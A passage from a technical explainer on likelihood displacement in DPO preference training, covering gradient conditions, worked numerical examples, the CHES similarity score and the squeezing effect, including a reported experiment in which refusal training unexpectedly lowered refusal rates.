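$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx \eta c\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a change in the gap of ηc‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. So a small step always widens the gap, whatever happens to the two responses individually. A model with only two parameters is enough to produce three different outcomes:

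| g_w | g_l | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

The changes are in units of ηc. In the last row, raising the first parameter makes both responses more likely, but it has twice the effect on the rejected response. The training step therefore lowers that parameter to widen the gap. This also makes the chosen response less likely, because it depends only on that parameter.

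The chosen response's likelihood falls whenever the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so g_l must be longer than g_w, and the two must also point in fairly similar directions. If they are at right angles, the inner product is zero, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If they point in opposing directions, raising the chosen response's likelihood also lowers the rejected one's, and lowering the rejected one's also raises the chosen one's.

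For a single pair, β and the reference model affect the update only through c, so they determine how fast each response's likelihood changes but not whether it rises or falls.

The condition is exact only for very small steps of plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling changes the inner products, so it can change which outcome occurs. The gradients also change during training, so the chosen response in a pair can become more likely at first, with both responses becoming less likely later.

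Yuan and colleagues (2024) called this dependence gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability includes the gradient of the other's. They apply the condition above to margin-based losses in general. On the TL;DR summarisation data, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries rose and fell together from step to step as the margin grew. Both ended higher than they began with Mistral 7B and lower with Llama 3 8B, within a plotted range of about 15 units of log-probability. The measurements came from an evaluation set, so the shared movement extended beyond the summaries used in training. Because the two models showed opposite trends on the same dataset, the form of the loss alone does not determine whether the log-probabilities fall.

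### How large the falls are

Most papers show the fall only as a curve, but *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for a small experiment. It trained GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probabilities are averages over the 100 pairs:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
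|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The average log-likelihood fell by 61 for the chosen responses and by 178 for the rejected ones. A fall of 61 makes a typical chosen response more than 10²⁶ times less likely than at the first measurement. More than half of that fall came in the first hundred epochs. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice, so the figures show the effect of many repeated steps rather than what happens in a usual DPO run.

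Cho and colleagues also used extreme training settings to make the dynamics visible. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of the UltraFeedback data for 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate Pipano and colleagues used. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, and that of the rejected response fell more steeply. The logarithm of the sum of the two probabilities declined steadily, which they take as evidence that probability shifted towards responses outside the data.

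The effect appears in other models too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M switched from SFT to DPO on HH-RLHF data, chosen and rejected log-probabilities could both drop even as the gap between them widened. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) plot the average likelihood of chosen responses falling as Mistral 7B trains with DPO. In the TL;DR runs, both likelihoods rose with the same base model, so the outcome evidently depends on the combination of model, data and training settings.

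### Near-identical responses

Pal and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation for pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as a worked solution to a maths problem and a copy with one wrong digit. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) summarises their finding that DPO has particular trouble teaching a model to produce the chosen response when the edit distance between the two responses is small, meaning that few changes are needed to turn one into the other.

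The tokens before the two responses first differ contribute nothing to the margin, because they have the same context and the same probability in both. If an update makes this shared opening less likely, that lowers the likelihood of both responses without affecting the loss.

After the difference, the same tokens follow different contexts, and here the gradient condition can turn against the chosen response. Suppose, to simplify, that the model uses the same two logits for the next token in both contexts, one for the correct token and one for everything else. In training the model has learned to be more confident after a correct step, so it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one. (The two contexts must differ in some fixed part of the logits for this to be possible; only the adjustable part is shared.) The gradients are

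$$g_w=(0.1,\,-0.1),\qquad g_l=(0.4,\,-0.4)$$

The two gradients point the same way, but the rejected response's gradient is four times as long because the model is less certain of its prediction there. At this token, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 and that of the rejected response by 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24.

These small losses add up. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, and that 100 tokens of this kind follow, each position with its own logits. The digit adds 0.9 to the chosen response's change and subtracts 1.1 from the rejected one's. The following tokens subtract another 6 from the chosen response's change and 24 from the rejected one's. The chosen response therefore changes by −5.1 and the rejected one by −25.1. The gap widens by 20, and 18 of that comes from text that both solutions contain.

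Different starting probabilities can make both responses more likely. If the correct token had a probability of 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.9 in the rejected one, the changes would be +0.24 and +0.06. Token overlap thus makes the two responses' likelihoods move together, and the relative size of the gradients determines whether they rise or fall. Real models lie somewhere between the lookup table, in which contexts share nothing, and this example, in which they share every adjustable logit.

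The two responses also don't need to share wording for both to become less likely. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback mostly pair separately written replies, yet the likelihood of the chosen responses fell in both datasets. Razin and colleagues later revised their account to measure similarity in the model's internal representations instead of the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still treat pairs that are similar for the model as the source of the problem. They identify these pairs by how close the reference model's likelihoods for the two responses are, and train on them with a separate procedure. But two unrelated responses can have nearly equal likelihoods by coincidence, so this is a looser criterion than similar gradients.

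### The steeper slope in the rejected response's probability

Several papers attribute the drop in both likelihoods to an imbalance in the loss. Feng and colleagues write the loss in terms of two ratios. The first, x₁, is the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss is x₂/x₁ times as steep in x₁ as it is in x₂. Once the chosen response is more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, x₂/x₁ is less than one, and the loss is more sensitive to x₂. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. Their analysis is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

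Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, make a similar argument using the probabilities themselves. The loss is π_w/π_l times as steep in the rejected response's probability, π_l, as in the chosen response's, π_w. For β below 1, as π_l approaches zero, the slope in π_l grows without limit and the slope in π_w approaches zero. On this account, DPO gradually stops promoting chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones.

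The trouble is that these slopes depend on the choice of units. Take a pair whose two responses both had a reference probability of 0.4, at β = 0.1. The chosen one is still at 0.4, but the rejected one is now a million times less likely than it was:

| Slope of the loss with respect to | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.050 | about 50,000 |
| Probability relative to the reference model | −0.020 | about 20,000 |
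| Log-probability | −0.020 | 0.020 |

The imbalance looks enormous in the first two rows and absent in the third, although the loss and the policy are the same. Training changes parameters, so the slope with respect to a probability must be multiplied by the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters, which equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. When the probability is tiny, multiplying by it exactly cancels the huge slope.

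In the formula from *The Alignment Paradox*, the derivative with respect to any logit, at any position, is never larger than β, however unlikely the response is. Xiao and colleagues argue instead that the rejected response's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero. They point to the term ∇π/π, but this equals ∇log π. In the table's example, the weight on both log-probabilities has dropped from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.02.

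A weaker imbalance remains. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length √2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This length is 0.14 at p = 0.9 and 1.27 at p = 0.1, and it never exceeds √2. As training makes rejected tokens unlikely and chosen ones likely, g_l tends to grow and g_w to shrink. If the two gradients point in similar directions, this brings the pair closer to the point where a step lowers both likelihoods. A long rejected response can have a similar effect because its gradient sums over more tokens.

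This may account for what Yan and colleagues observed in a toy experiment. They trained a three-layer network on four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. Chosen and rejected responses each started at a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs, the probability of the chosen responses rose and then fell, while that of the two unseen responses increased. Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to the diverging slopes. But if every prompt had separate logits, the slopes would still diverge and the chosen responses would keep rising. The network used the same weights for all four prompts, and this sharing can make a step lower a response it is meant to raise. Yan and colleagues also point to sharing when they say that the chosen response tends to fall with the rejected one because the two have many tokens and patterns in common.

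They also use their account to explain why DPO tends to work better with on-policy pairs. The policy wrote the rejected responses in such pairs, so these responses start out fairly likely and take longer to reach the region where suppression dominates. Replacing the slopes with gradient lengths gives the same prediction, since a likely token has a short gradient.

Experiments with modified losses don't separate the two explanations well. In Cho and colleagues' runs, the likelihood of chosen responses rose under the DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO losses, which are designed to keep it from falling. Xiao and colleagues' loss reduced the fall in Mistral 7B, but it combines a weaker push against the rejected response with a full-strength SFT term for the chosen one. Under the gradient condition alone, either change would help.

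### The average over the reference model's responses

A different argument, from a follow-up paper by Rafailov and three colleagues, *From r to Q* (2024), needs no gradients. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios under the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\le 0$$

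Once the policy differs from the reference model at all, the divergence is positive, so the reference model's responses have become less likely on average. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, as Cho and colleagues did in their main experiments. If SFT has taught the reference model to write responses just like the chosen ones, the chosen responses are typical samples from it, so their average log-probability must fall.

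The inequality covers the average log-ratio over all of the reference model's responses, so chosen responses can become more likely while others fall further. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first policy raised A, the chosen response, from 0.4 to 0.727 and cut B from 0.4 to 0.073. The average log-ratio is still negative, at −0.44, as the inequality requires. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore goes too far when it summarises an argument of this form as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response.

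A slightly more general identity shows when the argument applies. If π_w is the distribution that the chosen responses come from, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Chosen responses become more likely on average exactly when the policy ends up closer to their distribution than the reference model was. The first term on the right, which measures how far the reference model is from that distribution, is the most they can gain. Thorough supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses brings this term close to zero, so their average likelihood can barely rise but can still fall. It can rise much more if the reference model rarely writes such responses.

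Even after perfect SFT, the identity applies to fresh draws from π_w, so a model can still memorise the chosen responses in its training set and make them more likely while new ones of the same kind lose probability. The argument also isn't specific to DPO, since any training that changes the policy has the same effect on the reference model's responses. The required fall may be very small. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model in this direction is 2, the average loss is 2 units, far less than the 61 units in the GPT-2 run.

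### Interference between pairs

Everything so far concerns one pair at a time, but a training step normally combines many. With N pairs in a batch, the change in the chosen response of pair i is

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w^{i}\mid x^{i})\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\,\big\langle g_w^{i},\;g_w^{j}-g_l^{j}\big\rangle$$

Only one of the N terms comes from the response's own pair. In a batch of 200, if that term is +1 and the other 199 pairs contribute −0.01 each on average, the total is −0.99 and the response's likelihood falls. Weak overlap with other pairs can therefore outweigh a strong push in the right direction if most of the overlap has the same sign. This is plausible when all responses in a dataset share a style and the rejected ones have larger gradients, because making that style less likely then widens most of the margins at once.

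Early reports of the fall came from training on many pairs together, which makes it hard to separate a pair's own effect from that of the other pairs. Chen and colleagues credit one of these reports to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which compared several fine-tuning methods on small illustrative problems and on full-sized language models. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked at the two effects separately. After one gradient step on a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. After one step on a batch of pairs, however, many of the chosen responses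 became less likely.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to semantic correlation, in which an update for one response also changes the likelihood of others with related meanings. The comparison is good evidence that pairs interfere with each other, since the same kind of step gave different results for one pair and for many. It doesn't show that training on a single pair is always safe, because the one-pair test used only one example. The gradient condition allows both responses in other pairs to become less likely even when the model trains on one pair alone.

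Their theory, however, can't explain the fall. By their Theorem 2, a step raises a response's likelihood if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response that was chosen in its only comparison has won 100% of them, and the predicted share is always lower, so its likelihood must rise. The first-order formula behind this kind of result contains the square of the response's own derivative but omits the products with the gradients of other responses, through which one pair can lower the likelihood of another pair's chosen response. Omitting them amounts to assuming that the gradients of different responses never overlap. This assumption fails even for a lookup table when the responses share a prompt, because their probabilities must add up to one.

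The weights c_j can make interference worse over time. In the GPT-2 run from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, the weights of easy pairs fell almost to zero, so the hard pairs dominated each step. An easy pair's own gradient then does little to raise the likelihood of its chosen response, but updates from other pairs can still lower it. β and the reference model affect the direction of a step that combines many pairs, because they help determine each pair's weight.

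Pairs with the same prompt can interfere even without shared parameters. Suppose that five single-token responses, A to E, have independent logits, and that C has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. In the data, A beats B, C beats D and C beats E. These three comparisons have equal weight at the start of training, so a step raises A's logit by one unit and C's by two, and lowers those of B, D and E by one each. The average logit, weighted by probability, rises by 1.5. A's logit rises by only one, so its log-probability falls by 0.5, even though A won its only comparison. B's log-probability falls by 2.5, and the margin between A and B grows by as much as it would have without the other two comparisons.

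## Why similar pairs make the chosen response fall

When every token has an independent logit, training on a single pair can't lower the likelihood of its chosen response. In a real language model, however, all the logits at a position depend on one shared vector. Razin and colleagues worked out that, as a result, training on a pair tends to lower the likelihood of its chosen response when the model represents the two responses similarly, and that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning.

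### Hidden embeddings and unembeddings

To predict the next token, a language model uses a neural network to turn the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector h, called the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector u_z, called the unembedding, for each token z in its vocabulary. The logit of z is the inner product ⟨u_z, h⟩, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Directions in the space of these vectors often correspond to aspects of meaning, so tokens with related uses tend to have related unembeddings.

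A training step can change the logits by moving the hidden embedding, the unembeddings or both. The network behind h is too complicated to analyse exactly, so Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free vector that training can move directly. They also study the limit of very small steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, each step then moves h in the direction u_w − u_l, and the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

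$$\langle u_w-\bar u,\;u_w-u_l\rangle\;+\;(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

Here ū is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The term with ‖h‖² comes from updating the unembeddings. It equals the previous section's lookup-table result multiplied by ‖h‖², and it is never negative. If training left the hidden embedding fixed, the chosen token could therefore never become less likely. Razin and colleagues prove this as a separate proposition.

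Any fall has to come from the movement of h. Expanding the inner product gives some terms that are always positive or zero and two that can be negative:

$$-(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\langle u_w,u_l\rangle\;-\sum_{z\neq y_w,\,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle u_z,\;u_w-u_l\rangle$$

By Theorem 1, the chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding is closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have unembeddings pointing in the direction of the step. By Theorem 2, the log-probability of any other token z changes by ⟨u_z, u_w − u_l⟩ plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose unembeddings align most with the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings, and these tokens need not resemble the chosen one.

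### A case with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the vectors have two entries, and only the hidden embedding moves. The step direction is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability after h moves by (−0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.27 |
| Rejected | (2, 0) | 0.05 | −2 | −2.95 | 0.01 |
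| Third | (−1, 2) | 0.35 | +3 | +2.05 | 0.72 |

The changes in the middle columns are per unit of the step direction. The chosen token's logit doesn't change, because the step is at right angles to its unembedding. The third token's logit rises, and the probability-weighted average of the logits rises by 0.95, so the chosen token's probability falls. The gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' logits still widens by 2, so the DPO loss falls.

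The outcome reverses when the rejected token is less similar to the chosen one. If the rejected token's unembedding is (−2, 0) and the probabilities stay the same, the step direction becomes (3, 1). The chosen token's log-probability then rises by 2.25 and the third token's falls by 2.75.

Similarity doesn't guarantee a fall, though. The three probabilities in the table require a hidden embedding of about (3.0, 5.5). If the unembeddings moved at the same rate as h, they would add about 17.8 to the chosen token's change and turn the fall into a clear rise. In a real network, changes in every layer move the hidden embedding, so it may move much further in a step than a single free vector would. The theory doesn't model the network, so it doesn't predict how much further.

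Razin and colleagues split u_w − u_l into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it, to see how far real steps point towards the chosen token. The part at right angles was larger for all six combinations of model and tokens they examined. The most extreme case was Gemma-2B with "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one, where the part along the unembedding of "No" had a length of 0.16 and the part at right angles had a length of 3.14. Subtracting one negative word's unembedding from the other's had removed almost everything that pointed towards "No". This explains how unrelated tokens can gain probability. Whether a token with the opposite meaning gains depends on where its own unembedding lies.

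### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. They used 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means. A short round of SFT taught each model to answer with a single word, such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" for statements in favour and "Yes" or "Sure" for statements against. They then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten prompts per combination. To rule out unstable training, they discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step.

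| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Largest average gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes" +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" +0.71, " Yes" +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" +0.84, "no" +0.02 |
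| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | " yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" +0.86, "sure" +0.01 |

A leading space or a different capital makes a separate token, so " Yes" can take probability from "Yes". The falls in the chosen response's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. Training used a single prompt and one-token answers, so interference between pairs and shared text within the responses can't explain the falls. They also occurred in models that had skipped SFT, and when IPO replaced DPO.

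The most striking result came from training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes", which means the opposite of both, had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight valid runs.

But this didn't last. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90 on average and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run. The figures for the largest fall also need some care, because the fall is measured between any two steps and often starts from a high point that DPO itself had produced. In four of the six combinations, the chosen token ended with a higher probability than it had before DPO, so those runs show no likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' before-and-after definition. The brief early phase may still matter, since most DPO runs are short.

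Training on other pairs can lower the chosen response's likelihood further. Razin and colleagues extend the one-token analysis to datasets with many prompts, and find that another pair's influence depends on the probabilities the policy currently gives that pair's answers. Suppose that "Yes" is the chosen answer to one prompt, and that another prompt's pair prefers "Sure" to "Never". If the policy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Never" 0.05 on the first prompt, the second pair lowers the likelihood of "Yes" there and moves probability towards "Sure". This requires the two prompts' hidden embeddings to have a positive inner product, which held for every pair of prompts in the Persona subset. The result gives a mechanism for what Kim and colleagues call semantic spillover, which is harmless in this example.

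### A similarity score for longer responses

A response of many tokens has a hidden embedding at each position. Theorem 3 has a term for every pair of positions with one in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, and for every pair within the chosen response. Each term is the inner product of the two embeddings multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the policy's prediction errors at the two positions point the same way, for instance when both positions have the same next token and the policy gives it too little probability. When the coefficients are positive, similar embeddings across the two responses push the chosen response's likelihood down, and similar embeddings within the chosen response push it up.

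Across three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues therefore set all of them to one, which gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score has the same form as the gradient condition in the previous section, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute, because it needs only one forward pass and no gradients. But it is a rough approximation, since it ignores the unembedding terms and the sign of nearly a third of the coefficients.

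To test whether the score predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general instruction datasets. They took subsets of 512 pairs around five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model with DPO on each subset for one epoch. On UltraFeedback, the results followed the ranking exactly for every model tested. The average log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring subsets, and in the others it fell further as the score increased.

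Ranking the same pairs by edit distance barely helped to predict which ones would make the chosen response less likely. The chosen responses became more likely in nearly all of the ranked subsets, and the few falls were small. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings, another plausible measure of similarity, was no better a predictor. Pal and colleagues' explanation therefore applies to the near-copies they studied, but similar wording is a poor guide to which ordinary pairs cause the fall.

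Response length may confound this test. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If all inner products had the same value s, the score would be s·n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. A pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected response would score 10,000s, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000s.

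This pattern appears in the actual data. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B has two hair-braiding tutorials, with 268 tokens in the chosen response and 564 in the rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. Razin and colleagues didn't use the difference in length as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the score's success a token count would match. For the refusal experiment they used a normalised version, which divides the two parts of the score by n_w·n_l and n_w². In the example with equal inner products, this version is zero regardless of the lengths.

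### When training to refuse makes a model comply

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen one. The goal was only to make the models refuse more often, and the researchers did not try to keep them helpful.

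For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. One epoch of DPO, about a dozen updates, cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama refused twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email drawing retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

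Razin and colleagues then compared three ways of preventing this. The first added an SFT term for the chosen response to the loss. The second used "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which human raters had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as compliance. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
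|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

In the filtered run, the chosen responses became far less likely, yet the models refused more often, so the probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Adding the SFT term made the chosen responses more likely but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The log-probability of the chosen responses is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, even though displacement is defined as a fall in it.

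The filtering kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, which is fewer than 20. The benefit held when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the data, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. The comparison doesn't include a run on an equally small random sample, so some of the protection against falling refusal rates may come simply from training on less data, though that wouldn't explain why the refusal rate rose.

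The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, because pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses generally scored higher. A developer could select those mixed pairs from the judge's labels without computing embeddings. The gold pairs all had this form too, although the run that used them also had a learning rate five times lower. Both results suggest that for this task a clear difference in behaviour between the two responses matters more than the particular score.

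Pairs of refusals arise naturally when developers sample both responses from a model that is already fairly safe. Some developers discard pairs whose ratings are too close, as the LLM-jp-4 team did for helpfulness. This filter would remove a pair of equally good refusals, but not a pair of similar refusals that a reward model rates very differently.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

The harm from displacement depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability. In the Persona runs, a shift from "Yes" to " yes" is benign, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic. In the refusal experiment, it is benign for the model to shift to a differently worded refusal and catastrophic for it to shift to the pyramid-scheme email. Razin and colleagues chose these settings because the responses fall into clear categories. For open-ended requests, someone has to judge the new responses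 one by one, and many will be only slightly better or worse than the chosen one.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes displacement as catastrophic only when probability flows to responses with the opposite meaning. The original definition covers any substantially less preferable response. The difference matters for mathematics, where a wrong answer is useless even though it isn't the opposite of the right one. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic for maths problems because few responses are correct, and they think this explains earlier reports of DPO harming performance on maths benchmarks. By contrast, a request for a recipe has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another.

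Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved this ability in many models. They don't claim that their refusal result is universal. The result comes from two models with at most 8 billion parameters and a few hundred prompts of one kind, trained at the largest learning rate that was still stable. The experiment shows that displacement can undo safety training, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in a normal training run, where refusals are a small part of a mixed dataset.

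### Removing similar pairs from general data

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES score would also help with general instruction following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested this on UltraFeedback and found that filtering made the model worse. Plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment. The scores fell to 8.13 and 13.91 when filtering kept 90% of the pairs, and to 6.16 and 11.93 when it kept half. Computing the CHES scores also took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

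This result is compatible with the refusal experiment. If displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly benign, removing similar pairs prevents little harm and discards useful comparisons. In the refusal data, similar pairs were the main cause of the damage. The CHES score can accurately predict how far the chosen response will fall without identifying which pairs make the model worse.

Chen and colleagues also object to filtering on principle, arguing that similar pairs still carry information about which response is better. Their method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change that makes both responses less likely fails the check even if it widens the margin. In their experiments on models from five families, ComPO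 improved on existing direct alignment methods.

Pipano and colleagues attribute displacement to the divergence underlying the loss, not to similarity between the responses. Based on where each divergence function has its minimum, they expect displacement to be worst with DPO, milder with χPO (whose minimum is at about 0.57) and mildest with SquaredPO.

The choice of divergence can't be the whole explanation, because every run in the experiment with subsets of 512 pairs used the same loss, yet the likelihood of the chosen responses rose or fell depending on which pairs the model trained on. However, Pipano and colleagues' result concerns optima, and one epoch on 512 pairs stops far short of an optimum. Similarity between responses is the better-supported explanation for whether the likelihood rises or falls early in training, while the choice of divergence may matter more in longer training.

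## Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the probability they lose must go to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that most of it goes to the output that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it comes from the way a softmax redistributes probability when training makes one output less likely.

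### A step against one token

Suppose that a training step only lowers the log-probability of one token, y, in one context. The derivative with respect to each logit has the same form as in the lookup-table case, so a step of size s against y changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=s\,\big(p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y]\big)$$

The logit of y falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of the last one. The first three logits rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, and the last falls by 0.99. After the softmax, the new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002.

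The second and third tokens lost roughly a third of their probability, although the step didn't target them and their logits rose. This happened because their logits rose by less than the most likely token's, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The last token could lose at most 0.01, so more than 90% of the most likely token's gain came from the second and third tokens.

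The outcome depends on which token the step pushes down:

| Token pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Fourth | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| First | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

For small steps, a token other than y gains if its probability is greater than

$$\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

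This threshold is 0.53 when y is the fourth token, so only the most likely token gains probability. When y is the most likely token, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. The threshold rises with the sum of squares, which is large when one token dominates, so squeezing is stronger when the model is confident. The threshold also rises as p_y falls, so pushing down an unlikely token lowers the probability of more of the other tokens.

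Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down an output y in a linear classifier with fixed features, y always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. They describe the other effects as general trends and illustrate them with a simulated classifier of 50 classes. When the distribution was nearly flat, pushing one class down spread its probability evenly over the others. In a distribution with seven fairly likely classes, pushing down the most likely one moved probability to three of the other six. In the same distribution, pushing down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the most likely class and lowered all the others, including those three.

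### Why the push towards the chosen response does not cancel it

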